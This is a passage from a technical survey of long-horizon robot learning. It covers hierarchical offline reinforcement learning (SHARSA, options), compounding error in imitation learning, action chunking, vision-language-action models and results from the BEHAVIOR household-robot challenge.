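Errors in the value estimates do the most harm near the start of the lock. A wrong action in the first state wastes only one step, so the true values of the two actions differ by just one point out of several hundred. Even a small difference between the errors in their estimates can make the wrong action look better. Close to the goal, a wrong action forces the agent to repeat nearly the whole journey, so the values differ by much more, and the estimates are also more accurate.

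Longer returns count whatever the recorded robot did during those n steps, so if it spent 50 steps wandering, a good starting position will look worse than it is. The method works best when short stretches of the recordings are close to optimal, even if the recordings as a whole are not.

### Shortening the policy's horizon as well

The horizon discussed so far is the value horizon, the number of steps over which value estimates depend on one another. Park and colleagues distinguish it from the policy horizon, which is how far away the goal is when the policy chooses an action. Even with perfect value estimates, a policy for a long task has to learn which small movement best serves a distant goal. In the maze, the right first step may depend on the entire layout.

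A hierarchy shortens the policy horizon by splitting each decision between two policies. The upper policy takes the final goal and outputs a subgoal a short way ahead, and the lower policy outputs an action to reach that subgoal. The kitchen robot divided its work in a similar way, using subtasks written in words, but here nobody had to name the subtasks. In training, the upper policy learned to predict the state 50 steps later in a recording (25 in the button puzzles), and the lower policy learned the action the recorded robot took on the way to that state.

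The researchers' own method, SHARSA, combines this hierarchy with n-step returns. To choose an action, it goes through these steps:

1. The upper policy proposes 32 subgoals similar to those in the recordings.
2. A value estimate, trained with n-step returns, scores how useful each subgoal is for reaching the final goal.
3. SHARSA picks the subgoal with the highest score.
4. The lower policy imitates the recorded actions that led to such a subgoal.

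A variant called double SHARSA also scores 32 candidate actions at the lower level. The usual approach improves a choice through many small adjustments, but a button is either on or off, so a subgoal that makes it slightly more on has no meaning. Choosing among complete proposals avoids this problem. The usual approach did worse when the researchers tried it inside SHARSA, especially on the button puzzles.

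The table gives average success rates at the end of training. Hierarchical flow BC differs from flow BC only in its two-level policy, and HIQL adds a two-level policy to a method closely related to IQL.

| Method | Horizon shortened | Eight cubes, 1 billion transitions | 20 buttons, 1 billion | 24 buttons, 1 billion | Maze, 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow BC | Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
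| IQL | Neither | 0% | 19% | 12% | 17% |
| CRL | Neither | 0% | 19% | 12% | 76% |
| SAC+BC | Neither | 0% | 16% | 16% | 36% |
| SAC+BC with n-step returns | Value | 0% | 71% | 36% | 91% |
| Hierarchical flow BC | Policy | 27% | 5% | 4% | 27% |
| HIQL | Policy | 22% | 10% | 10% | 76% |
| SHARSA | Both | 21% | 96% | 71% | 53% |
| Double SHARSA | Both | 16% | 98% | 72% | 68% |

The two kinds of shortening helped with different tasks. On the 20-button board, n-step returns raised SAC+BC from 16% to 71%, while a hierarchy without value estimates reached only 5%. With the cubes, n-step returns alone did not help, and every method that scored above zero had a two-level policy. Only SHARSA and its variant had some success on most of the test goals in all four tasks.

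Still, SHARSA did not solve the general problem. It was not the best method in the maze or with the cubes, and its success rate with the cubes fell from 36% to 21% when the data grew from 100 million transitions to a billion. On the 24-button board, every method scored zero on one of the five test goals. Its two-level hierarchy reduces the number of error-prone estimates by only a fixed factor, so a task ten times longer would still need ten times as many. Park and colleagues left open how to extend the hierarchy to tasks of any length.

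### Options: actions that last

The idea of acting in larger units is much older. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave it a general form called the options framework. An option is a way of behaving for a while, and it has three parts:

- **The initiation set** is the set of states in which the option can start.
- **The internal policy** chooses the actions while the option runs.
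- **The termination condition** gives the probability, in each state, that the option ends there.

An option for opening a door, for example, can start only when there is a door. Its policy reaches for the handle, grasps it and turns it, and the option ends when the door is open. A single action also counts as an option that always ends after one step, so a system can choose between single actions and longer options in the same way.

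Sutton and colleagues illustrated the benefit with a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. An agent can move up, down, left or right, though a third of its moves go in the wrong direction. In each room it also has two options, each of which takes it to one of the room's doorways. Ignoring the wrong moves, a route of twelve single moves is one of 4¹², or about 17 million, possible sequences. If the route passes through one doorway and ends at another, the agent can use options to make only two decisions with two choices each, which gives four possible sequences.

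Options also shorten the value horizon. When the goal was a doorway and the agent planned with single moves, accurate values spread one cell further from the goal in each round of calculation, so most cells still had no useful value after two rounds. With the doorway options, values covered the whole grid after two rounds.

A poor set of options can make the best solution impossible. When the researchers moved the goal to the middle of a room, an agent with only the doorway options could not plan a route to it, because every option ended at a doorway. In learning experiments it sometimes reached the goal by chance while walking between doorways, but in the long run it did worse than agents that could also make single moves. With single moves added, planning gave nearly correct values everywhere by the fourth round. But each extra option is another choice to consider, and too many can slow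 planning.

The researchers also let an agent abandon an option partway through if switching to another had a higher estimated value. They proved that, if the value estimates are correct, switching this way does not make the agent's behaviour worse. SHARSA goes further by choosing a new subgoal before every action.

In the four rooms, people had chosen the doorways as subgoals. Researchers have also tried to find subgoals automatically, for example by looking for states that successful attempts pass through and failed ones do not, or states that connect two otherwise separate regions. SHARSA doesn't need to identify special states, because any state far enough ahead in a recording can serve as a subgoal.

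### Does the hierarchy help, or the exploration?

Single actions can in principle achieve anything that options can, so a hierarchy helps only by making good behaviour easier to find or to learn. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, tried to separate these benefits. Unlike in the offline studies, the robot collected its own experience.

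The experiments used four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to walk around a corner or push a block. In the best hierarchical method tested, the upper policy chose a new target position every ten steps, and the lower policy moved the legs to reach it. This method did well on tasks where agents without a hierarchy made almost no progress.

Hierarchy might help during training because rewards have fewer steps to pass back through, or because the value of a target position is easier to estimate than the value of a set of joint forces. It might also help exploration, because random joint forces mostly cancel out, while a random target takes the robot somewhere new.

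The researchers first changed how long each upper-level decision lasted, separately for training and for exploration. In training, decisions longer than one step were crucial in two of the four tasks, but lengthening them further did not consistently help. In exploration, longer decisions tended to help in three tasks. But even with one-step decisions, the hierarchical agent often made some progress, so the length of its decisions could not explain its whole advantage.

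They then trained a non-hierarchical agent on a mixture of data, 30% from the hierarchical agent and the rest its own. With three-step returns, this agent performed about as well as the hierarchical one in three tasks and slightly worse in the fourth. Multi-step returns alone had not been enough for an agent that explored in the ordinary way. These results suggest that the hierarchical agent's main advantage was the experience it collected.

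Finally, the researchers designed two simpler ways to explore. One alternated between a policy that sought the task's reward and another that walked to random positions. The other trained five reward-seeking policies and picked one at random to act for a while. Neither had an upper policy that gave instructions to a lower one, yet each matched the hierarchical method in three of the four tasks. As in the hierarchical method, the robot pursued one course of action for several steps, and each policy had its own network. Merging the networks made performance worse.

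Park and colleagues trained all their systems on fixed recordings, so exploration can't explain their results. With the cubes, splitting one imitation policy into two raised success from zero to 27%, without any estimates of reward. Hierarchy can therefore make a policy easier to learn even when the data already contain the necessary behaviour.

Both studies found that multi-step returns help, but only one found a further benefit in training, perhaps because their tasks differed. The four-legged robot had to push at most one block, while the arm had to arrange eight cubes. Having more objects probably makes it harder for a single policy to learn which movement serves a distant goal. Nachum and colleagues limited their conclusions to the tasks and designs they had tested, and did not examine whether a hierarchy helps a system reuse its skills on new tasks.

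### When the number of steps misleads

If exploration accounts for much of the difficulty, the number of steps may be a poor guide to how hard a task is. In the puzzle of twenty two-way choices, only one sequence earned a reward. The puzzle would be much easier if every correct choice earned a point and the learner saw only the total at the end, even though the task would be just as long and the reward would come just as late.

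To test the first choice, the learner can try each alternative and make the remaining choices at random. The total averages 1 + 19/2 = 10.5 points after a correct first choice and 9.5 after a wrong one. About a hundred games with each alternative are usually enough to detect the difference. The learner can then fix the first choice and test the next one in the same way, solving the whole puzzle in about 4,000 games. In the original version, random play after a correct first choice earns the reward only about once in 524,000 (2¹⁹) games, so the learner would need hundreds of thousands of games to notice any difference.

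Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, built a measure of difficulty on this idea. They imagine a learner that tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with random play m times, and keeps the first action of the best sequence. It then repeats the procedure for the next action. If there are A possible actions at each of T steps, this takes

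T² × Aᵏ × m = T² × A^(k + log_A m)

steps of play in total. The effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A m with which the learner has at least an even chance of finding the best policy. For the puzzle with a point for every correct choice, k = 1 and m = 100 are enough, so the effective horizon is below 8. For the version with a single rewarded sequence it is about 20, the same as the number of steps.

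Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the effective horizon for 155 environments: 67 from Atari games, 55 from a set of generated video games and 33 small grid worlds. They ran two standard algorithms, PPO and the deep Q-network, for up to five million steps in each. In the environments where PPO found the best policy, the amount of practice it needed had a correlation of 0.24 with a worst-case formula based on the number of steps and actions, and 0.81 with a formula based on the effective horizon. For the deep Q-network, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.74.

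In 104 of the environments, an agent could play optimally by always choosing the action that does best when followed by random play. PPO found the best policy in 80 of these (77%), but in only 15 of the other 51 (29%). In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. The worst-case formula predicts that learning takes more than 10²⁵ steps of practice, but both algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million.

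The measure also reflects added rewards, such as milestone rewards, because they change the result of random play, but it predicted their effect less well in the grid worlds. The correlation between the predicted and actual change in practice was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for the deep Q-network, for which an older measure did better.

The researchers could calculate the effective horizon only with a complete table of an environment's states, which limited the environments to at most 200 steps. They also considered only a finite list of actions with fully predictable results, so the figures do not apply directly to robots with continuous movements. The measure also does not account for generalisation, the ability to apply what works in one situation to similar ones.

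The offline robot results are also weak evidence that a task with more steps isn't always harder. Each maze recording lasted 4,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for the cubes, although recording length isn't the same as task length. CRL, which has no hierarchy, succeeded in 76% of the maze trials and none of the cube trials.

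## Robots that copy demonstrations: errors in continuous actions

Imitation learning spares a robot most of the trial and error of searching for reward, but the robot never copies perfectly, and in a long task every small error changes the situation it must act in next. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes training a pair of low-cost robot arms to thread a Velcro cable tie. The left gripper lifts the tie, the right gripper grasps its tail in mid-air, and the arms push one end through a loop 3 mm wide. An error of a few millimetres in the first grasp grows during the second and can exceed 10 mm by the time the robot tries to thread the loop. The robot lifted the tie in 92% of trials, grasped the tail in 40% and threaded the loop in 20%.

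A person recorded 100 demonstrations by moving two smaller arms, which the robot's arms followed. Demonstrations in these experiments took 400 to 700 steps, at 50 actions per second. The person seldom held the tie in the wrong place, so the recordings contain few examples of how to continue from there. With so few examples to learn from, a policy in that position is likely to make a larger error next, which takes it further from the recorded examples. The formula p^n leaves out this effect because it treats errors as independent.

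Compounding error and poor visibility both contributed to the failures. The tie was black, and the cameras showed it against a dark background, so the robot often couldn't locate it precisely.

### How fast mistakes can multiply

Suppose that a policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε (epsilon) per step, measured on the states in the expert's demonstrations, and that each step can cost at most one point. If mistakes had no consequences, they would cost about Tε points over T steps. In the worst case, the policy never finds its way back after its first mistake and gets every later step wrong. The first mistake can happen at any of T steps, has a probability of at most ε at each, and costs at most T points. The expected cost is therefore at most

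T × ε × T = T²ε.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved this bound in 2010 and gave an example in which the number of mistakes does grow with the square of the task's length. With ε = 0.001, a policy that never recovers from a mistake makes about 5 mistakes on average in 100 steps, 19 in 200 and 71 in 400. If one mistake didn't lead to others, the averages would be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.

One remedy is to collect expert advice in the states that the learner itself reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, called their method DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

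1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy.
5. Repeat, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

If the policy drifts towards the edge of a road, the next round of data shows how to steer back. Ross and colleagues proved that the extra loss is then about uTε, where ε now measures errors in the states the learner visits. The number u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a driver can correct a swerve within a few seconds, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. If the swerve sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

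DAgger did better than earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros. It is awkward to use on a real robot because the operator has to specify the right movement for thousands of positions without controlling the arm or seeing the result. Zhao and colleagues considered this slow and unnatural with their equipment.

### When length does no harm

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) argues that demonstrations alone may be enough. It studies policies that assign a probability to each possible action and are trained by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the expert's action. The loss is about 0.01 if the policy gave that action a probability of 0.99, and about 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. Language models are also trained by log loss.

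Their argument looks at whole runs instead of single steps. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, it is in states that the expert would also have reached. For an expert that always does the same thing in the same state, the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is therefore the same whether the learner or the expert is in control. This means that the demonstrations can be used to measure it. A disagreement costs at most R, the largest total reward that a run can earn. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reward lost is at most

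8R × ln(2N/δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations and N the number of candidate policies. The length of the task does not appear. With a million candidates, R = 1, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 demonstrations, the learner loses at most 0.14 of a point, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand.

This is compatible with the T² bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues instead calculated how rare a mistake anywhere in the run becomes with more demonstrations. Their result depends on several conditions:

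- The candidates include a policy that matches the expert exactly.
- The expert is consistent. If it varies its actions at random, learning can take many more demonstrations.
- One policy serves for all steps. If the learner needs a separate rule for each step, longer tasks leave more to learn, and DAgger can help.
- The total reward does not grow with the task. If every step can earn a point, the loss grows in proportion to length, though no longer with its square.

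The researchers also lengthened the episodes in the Atari game BeamRider and in Walker2d, a simulation of a walking robot. The share of reward lost stayed about the same in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider.

### Actions that never match exactly

Both analyses count wrong actions, and when actions are continuous, almost every action counts as wrong because it doesn't match the expert's exactly. If the expert turns a joint to 31.4159 degrees and the learner turns it to 31.42, that is an error even if the difference doesn't matter. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a learner shown n points of a suitable curve can estimate the rest to within about 1/n and still almost never hit the exact value. The error rate ε is then 1, and the earlier bounds guarantee nothing. Rounding the actions to a finite list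 makes exact matches possible again but introduces small errors.

Whether small errors matter depends on whether they shrink or grow. Let x be a gripper's distance from the expert's path in millimetres, and let u be the correction that the policy adds:

next x = 0.8x + u.

Without any correction, the gripper's distance x from the path shrinks by a fifth at every step, so the system is stable. The expert applies a correction u = −0.5x, which makes the distance shrink faster. But in the demonstrations the expert is always exactly on the path, so the recordings contain only x = 0 and u = 0. A learner that learns u = 0.3x therefore fits the recordings perfectly. The table shows what happens after something pushes the gripper 0.01 mm off the path.

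| Correction | Distance multiplies by | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: −0.5x | 0.3 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| None | 0.8 | 0.001 mm | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Learner: 0.3x | 1.1 | 0.026 mm | 1.2 mm | 138 mm |

If the learner had only three actions (left, stay and right), it could copy "stay" exactly and would never leave the path through its own error. When actions are continuous, it will stray slightly from the path, and the demonstrations never showed what to do from there.

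In this example, a cautious learner could avoid the danger by not correcting at all. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that this does not always work. They constructed two systems that are stable both on their own and under their experts' control. The demonstrations do not show which system the learner is controlling, but the right reaction to a deviation in one makes deviations grow in the other. A policy that did nothing would be stable in both systems but would fail to copy the experts' actions. Any smooth policy that copies the experts closely is unstable in at least one system.

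The error in use can therefore exceed the best achievable error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows like 1.05^H over H steps, up to a ceiling. The value of 1.05^H is about 131 after 100 steps and 17,300 after 200. The result covers every method that learns only from the demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning, if the resulting policy reacts smoothly to changes in the state, uses only the current state, and has either no randomness or the same randomness in every state. If the system is unstable on its own, the error can grow exponentially even for policies without these properties.

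These are worst cases, and the proofs don't show how many real tasks resemble them. Walker2d also has continuous actions, yet the loss there did not grow with length, possibly because the expert's movements varied enough to show how it handles deviations. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain imitation avoids exponential growth when the expert's states are sufficiently spread out, but nobody has checked whether this explains the Walker2d result.

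The paper also simulates a difficult case of its own. During training, the policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in use rose, so a developer who checked only the demonstrations would have seen steady improvement. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system's own stability kept the effects of those actions small.

### Acting in chunks

Zhao and colleagues developed Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), which reduces the number of decisions a robot makes. ACT predicts a short sequence of future actions, called an action chunk, and the robot carries out the whole chunk before deciding again. With chunks of 100 actions, a 500-step run needs five decisions instead of 500.

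"Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware" compares policies trained to predict actions in chunks of different lengths. Success rates were averaged over two simulated tasks, each with scripted and human demonstrations. Policies that predicted one action at a time succeeded in 1% of trials, and those that predicted chunks of 100 actions succeeded in 44%. Success fell slightly with chunks of 200 and 400. Two other imitation methods also improved when they were changed to predict chunks.

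On the real arms, ACT inserted a battery in 96% of trials, put a shoe on a model foot in 92%, opened a plastic bag in 88% and a small cup in 84%, and hung up a piece of tape in 64%. The only other method tested on all the real tasks predicted one action at a time and never completed any of them. It also processed images differently, so predicting actions in chunks may not explain the whole gap.

With fewer decisions to make, the policy has fewer chances to react badly to its own errors. Chunks of actions also help with pauses. If a demonstrator stopped for a moment, the camera images before and after the pause look the same, and a policy that chooses one action at a time may stop there and never start moving again. A chunk can contain the whole pause and the movement that follows.

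A chunk ends after a fixed number of actions, perhaps in the middle of a grasp, and has no goal of its own. Chunking therefore reduces the number of decisions in a task without dividing the task into subtasks that serve its final goal.

#### Why a stable system matters

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, worked out when chunks prevent exponential growth. The gripper example can show the idea. Suppose that the faulty learner expects any deviation to fade by a fifth at every step. At a distance x, it plans corrections of 0.3x, 0.24x, 0.192x and so on, and carries out the first L of them before looking again. Over one chunk, the distance then multiplies by

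0.8^(L−1) × (0.8 + 0.3L).

| Chunk length L | Distance multiplies per chunk by | Distance after 100 steps, from 0.01 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 138 mm |
| 2 | 1.12 | 2.9 mm |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.018 mm |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.003 mm |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.00001 mm |

The learner still corrects in the wrong direction. But within a chunk it can't respond to the growing distance, so the system's own stability has time to reduce that distance. In chunks of five or more actions, this reduction outweighs the bad corrections.

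Zhang and colleagues proved a general version, in which the error in use is at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task. This holds if the system is stable without feedback, the learner plans with a model in which its own policy is stable, and the chunks are long enough. The model need not be accurate. The necessary chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system, so fairly short chunks can be enough.

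The robot also has to carry out the chunk, because predicting ten actions, performing one and then predicting again leaves the original problem in place. In a simulated tool-hanging task, the researchers separately varied how many actions the policy predicted and how many it carried out. Carrying out slightly longer chunks raised success sharply, while the number predicted mattered much less. The expert was consistent and the policy received the full state, so pauses and hidden information can't explain the benefit.

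In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, chunks made performance much worse. A running body is unstable without feedback, so a small error grows while the policy acts without new observations. Robot arms are usually stable in this sense, because the policy sets target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. ACT's actions were also target positions, for the joints. But the controller stabilises only the arm. It doesn't correct what happens to objects, such as a cup that the gripper has knocked over, so the theory covers a manipulation task less fully than it covers the arm's movement.

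#### What chunks cost

A robot that carries out a chunk of actions without checking new observations cannot respond to surprises until the chunk ends. At 50 actions per second, a 100-action chunk takes two seconds. If a plate slips just after the chunk begins, the robot keeps moving for nearly two seconds as if it still held the plate. Zhao and colleagues attributed the lower success with very long chunks partly to this slow reaction and partly to the difficulty of predicting so many actions at once.

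They reduced the problem by having the policy predict a new chunk at every step and averaging all the predictions made for the current moment. This makes movements smoother and lets the robot use new observations sooner. But the average gives more weight to older predictions, so the robot still reacts with some delay.

#### Demonstrations with deliberate errors

Another remedy is to change the data. Zhang and colleagues added random disturbances to the expert's movements in some demonstrations and recorded the actions the expert had intended. In the gripper example, a push of 1 mm would show that the expert corrects by −0.5 mm, so the learner could no longer learn the response 0.3x. They proved that training on a mixture of disturbed and undisturbed demonstrations avoids exponential growth in errors even when the system is unstable without feedback, provided that the expert can stabilise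 the system and that both the expert and the system respond smoothly.

On HalfCheetah, randomly disturbing the expert's actions during demonstrations worked about as well as DAgger, and the expert had to provide data only once. Recording the disturbed actions as the expert's intended actions ruined the policy. The method is less suitable for delicate work, and Zhao and colleagues rejected it because a random push while threading a cable tie may spoil the demonstration.

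### How a vision-language-action model works

ACT trained a new network of about 80 million parameters for each task, from ten to twenty minutes of demonstrations. Each network learned about objects only from those recordings and took no instructions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot actions, so the same model can attempt many tasks. The kitchen robot in *MEM* uses a VLA, as do many entries in household-robot competitions.

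The largest part of the robot's control model is usually a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. The control model divides each camera image into small patches and turns each patch, and the words of the instruction, into lists of numbers. The robot's joint positions are added as further numbers. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, combines all of these. The model can then relate the word "sponge" to a part of the image, even if few robot demonstrations contain that sponge.

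The model must also produce movements. Some earlier systems divided each joint's range into bins and predicted a bin, much as a language model predicts a word. This makes an exact match with the demonstration possible, but limits precision. Many newer VLAs have a separate, smaller network, the action module, which uses the vision-language model's internal results to produce a chunk of continuous actions at once. π0, which the company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2024, predicts 50 actions at a time this way.

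The action module commonly learns by flow matching, which teaches it to turn random numbers into a plausible chunk. For each training example, it follows these steps:

1. Take a recorded chunk A and a chunk Z of random numbers of the same size.
2. Choose a number s between 0 and 1 and mix the two: (1 − s)Z + sA.
3. Give the action module the mixture, the value of s and the information from the cameras and the instruction.
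4. Train it to predict A − Z, the direction from the random numbers to the recorded actions.

For a single joint, suppose the recorded target is 30 degrees and the random number is 10. Halfway between them the mixture is 20, and the correct prediction is +20, the target minus the random number. In use there is no recorded target, so the module starts from random numbers and takes ten steps, each time predicting a direction and moving by a tenth of the predicted amount. If it predicts +20 each time, the joint target rises from 10 to 30 in steps of two degrees. A real chunk contains hundreds of such numbers, and the module refines them together.

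This procedure is useful because people do the same task in different ways. Suppose half the demonstrators reach around a bottle on the left and half on the right. A network trained to predict one answer with the smallest squared error will output the average movement, which knocks the bottle over. With flow matching, the early steps favor neither side strongly, but once the unfinished chunk leans to one side, the later steps take it further in that direction. Different random numbers therefore lead to different complete movements.

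The randomness in such a policy depends on the state, so the policy is not one of the "simple" policies for which Simchowitz and colleagues proved their strongest result. In their simulations, a diffusion policy, which also builds actions from random numbers, did better than plain imitation, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. They have not proved that such policies avoid the problem in general, and they showed that a broader group of random policies still has a weaker form of it.

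Chunks also give a large model time to compute. At 50 actions per second, each action lasts 0.02 seconds. ACT took about 0.01 seconds per prediction, which is fast enough to choose each action separately, but a model that takes 0.1 seconds could not do this. A VLA can process the images once per chunk and use only the smaller action module for the repeated refinements.

Developers usually train a VLA in stages. They start with a pretrained vision-language model, train it on demonstrations of many tasks, often from several kinds of robot, and then train it on a smaller set of careful demonstrations of the intended task. The robot data still come mostly from people who do the task well, so they contain few recoveries from mistakes. Developers can add recoveries by letting an operator take over when the robot goes wrong and training on the correction, which is a practical variant of DAgger.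 Some also use reinforcement learning on the real robot.

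## Household tasks in simulation

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly competition based at Stanford University, tests policies on whole chores that take several minutes each. The robot and the houses are simulated, so every team faces the same trials and software can check the outcome. The robot has a mobile base, two arms with grippers, and cameras on its head and wrists. It has to move between rooms, handle several objects, and often use both arms at once.

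The chores come from BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of 1,000 everyday activities. Its simulator models hinged doors, liquids, soft objects, and changes such as cooking and slicing. The competition used 50 of the activities in 2025 and 100 in 2026.

### From an instruction to a goal condition

Turning on a radio is one of the simplest tasks. In the demonstrations, the robot lifts the radio, switches it on and puts it back. The simulator checks a goal condition rather than these movements. The condition is a logical statement about the objects, written in a formal language called BDDL.

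Most tasks have several conditions, and a robot fully succeeds only if all of them hold at the end of the trial. The Q-score is the share that hold, so a robot that puts four of five required items in the fridge scores 0.8 but does not fully succeed. If the goal allows alternatives, the score uses the one the robot came closest to meeting. According to BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025), the organisers rank teams by average Q-score because it gives credit for progress.

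The average share of a task's conditions that a system meets (the Q-score) can differ widely from its full-success rate. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, tested their system 30 times on each task. When it sorted vegetables, it met 71% of the conditions on average but finished the whole task only once. On the radio task, the Q-score equalled the full-success rate in every round of tests, which suggests that the task has only one condition, that the radio is on.

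These results also allow a rough check of the formula p^n. Scores on three of the tasks rise in steps consistent with a goal of eight conditions. If each condition were met independently, the chance of meeting all eight would be the average share of conditions met, raised to the eighth power.

| Task | Conditions met | Full success if independent | Full success measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting away toys | 89% | 40% | 43% |
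| Storing food | 83% | 23% | 37% |
| Setting the table | 67% | 4% | 23% |

The formula works well for the toys but badly for setting the table. When the robot set the table, its failures tended to occur in the same trials, so more trials ended in full success than if the failures had been spread out. Some starting arrangements may have been harder than others.

In 2025, the demonstrations lasted 6.6 minutes on average, and about 14 minutes for the longest tasks. At 30 actions per second, an average demonstration contains about 12,000 actions, each setting 23 numbers for the base, torso, arms and grippers. BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025) allowed the robot twice the average demonstration time for each task.

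### The 2025 competition

The organisers supplied 10,000 demonstrations, 200 for each task. In the test trials, the robot and the objects it needed started in new positions, but the objects themselves and the rest of the house stayed the same. The competition therefore did not test whether a robot could work in an unfamiliar home.

The best of the 18 entries, from three independent researchers, fully completed 12.4% of the held-out trials and had a Q-score of 0.26. NVIDIA's team, Comet, completed 11.4% and had a Q-score of 0.25. Successful trials contributed 0.124 to the winner's Q-score and partial successes contributed the other 0.136, so its unsuccessful trials met only about 16% of the conditions on average.

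#### How the winning system worked

In *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025) started from π0.5, a successor to the VLA π0. Because the 50 tasks were fixed in advance, the team replaced the written instructions with a learned code for each task. They also made three larger changes to deal with the robot's place in the task, how it generated movements, and failed grasps.

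A policy that receives only the current images cannot distinguish a robot that has just picked up the radio from one that is about to put it down. The researchers divided each demonstration into 5 to 15 stages of equal duration and trained the model to predict the current stage. Single predictions were often wrong during a trial, so the system kept the last three. It moved on if at least two were for the next stage, or if all three were for the stage after that. It went back only if all three were for the previous stage. The policy then received the chosen stage as an additional input.

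These stages are periods of time and have no goals. They indicate roughly where the policy is in the task, but nothing checks whether the policy has done what each stage was for.

The second change concerned flow matching, which produces a chunk of actions by refining random numbers. These numbers are normally independent. In real movements, however, a joint's position changes little from one moment to the next, and several joints often move together. The first refinement steps have to create all of this structure, while the later ones have little left to do. Larchenko and colleagues measured the correlations between the 690 numbers in a chunk (30 actions of 23 numbers each) and drew their random numbers from

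N(0, 0.5Σ + 0.5I),

a normal distribution with mean zero. Σ is the table of measured correlations and I the corresponding table for independent numbers. If two numbers have a correlation of 0.9 in real chunks, their random starting values have a correlation of 0.45.

The correlations also helped join one chunk to the next. The robot carried out 26 of its 30 predicted actions and kept the last four as a guide for the start of the next chunk. When the guide changed those early actions, the system used the correlations to adjust the later ones. For two numbers with a correlation of 0.45, a change of 2 units in one would change the other by 0.9.

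The third change was a hand-written rule that opened the gripper whenever it was closed at a stage in which no demonstration of that task had it closed. Without it, the robot often missed an object, closed its gripper on empty air and then did nothing useful, because the demonstrations almost never showed a gripper reopening after a failed grasp. In selected tasks where failed grasps were common, the rule roughly doubled the success rate.

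The team gave no comparable figure for the other two changes because it had little computing power for controlled tests. He and colleagues later used the same kind of stage tracking on 100 tasks. Their system fully completed 26.9% of trials with predicted stages, and 25.2% when they divided the time limit into equal stages and followed the clock. Knowing the stage more accurately helped a little, but they did not test a version without stages.

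#### Why the robots failed

Larchenko and colleagues labelled the causes of failure in 15 of the 50 tasks. The most common cause, at about a third of failures, was poor dexterity, meaning the robot could not reliably pick up or release objects. The second was losing track of the task, for example by doing steps in the wrong order or stopping too early. The third was confused behaviour, probably in situations that the demonstrations did not cover.

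Search was a smaller problem because randomness in the policy's movements made the robot explore surprisingly well, though it sometimes covered the same area repeatedly. The robot also fell backwards while squatting, got stuck against furniture, or tried to reach through a table instead of going round it. The team, which competed as Robot Learning Collective, warns that the labels are subjective.

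The causes also overlap. Clumsiness makes a robot miss a grasp, but the miss ends the task only if the robot can't try again. When the operator failed at a step while recording a demonstration, the simulator went back to the start of that step. This let operators record long tasks, but it also removed failures and recoveries from the data, leaving the gap that DAgger is meant to fill.

Training on many tasks partly filled this gap. Policies trained on one task never recovered from mistakes, while the policy trained on all 50 sometimes picked up objects it had dropped. Picking something up from the floor is an ordinary step in some chores, so the policy could reuse that step to recover in others. It also learned to reopen an empty gripper, but did so too rarely to raise the overall success rate by much.

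Larchenko and colleagues concluded that duration did not seem to be a fundamental obstacle. Full success was less likely on longer tasks because more steps could go wrong, but the robot could still complete parts of them. The tasks it never fully completed usually contained one step that needed great precision, or a sequence that it had to follow carefully. This conclusion comes from comparing different chores, and nobody tested it by lengthening a task while keeping its steps equally difficult.

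#### What Comet tested

*Openpi Comet* (Qu, Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments behind the NVIDIA entry, which also used π0.5. The team trained policies on 1, 7, 10 or all 50 tasks and tested them on the full set. Training on single tasks produced successes on only two tasks, and training on more tasks raised that number.

They then ran the policy from slightly altered starting positions and added only the successful runs to the training data. Three rounds of this raised the Q-score on the public trials from 0.19 to 0.22. Picking the best version of the policy for each trial afterwards gave a score of 0.31, so different versions succeeded in different trials.

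They tested smaller design choices only on the radio task. Longer chunks helped up to a point:

| Actions per chunk | Success on the radio task |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0% |
| 16 | 10% |
| 32 | 30% |
| 50 | 25% |

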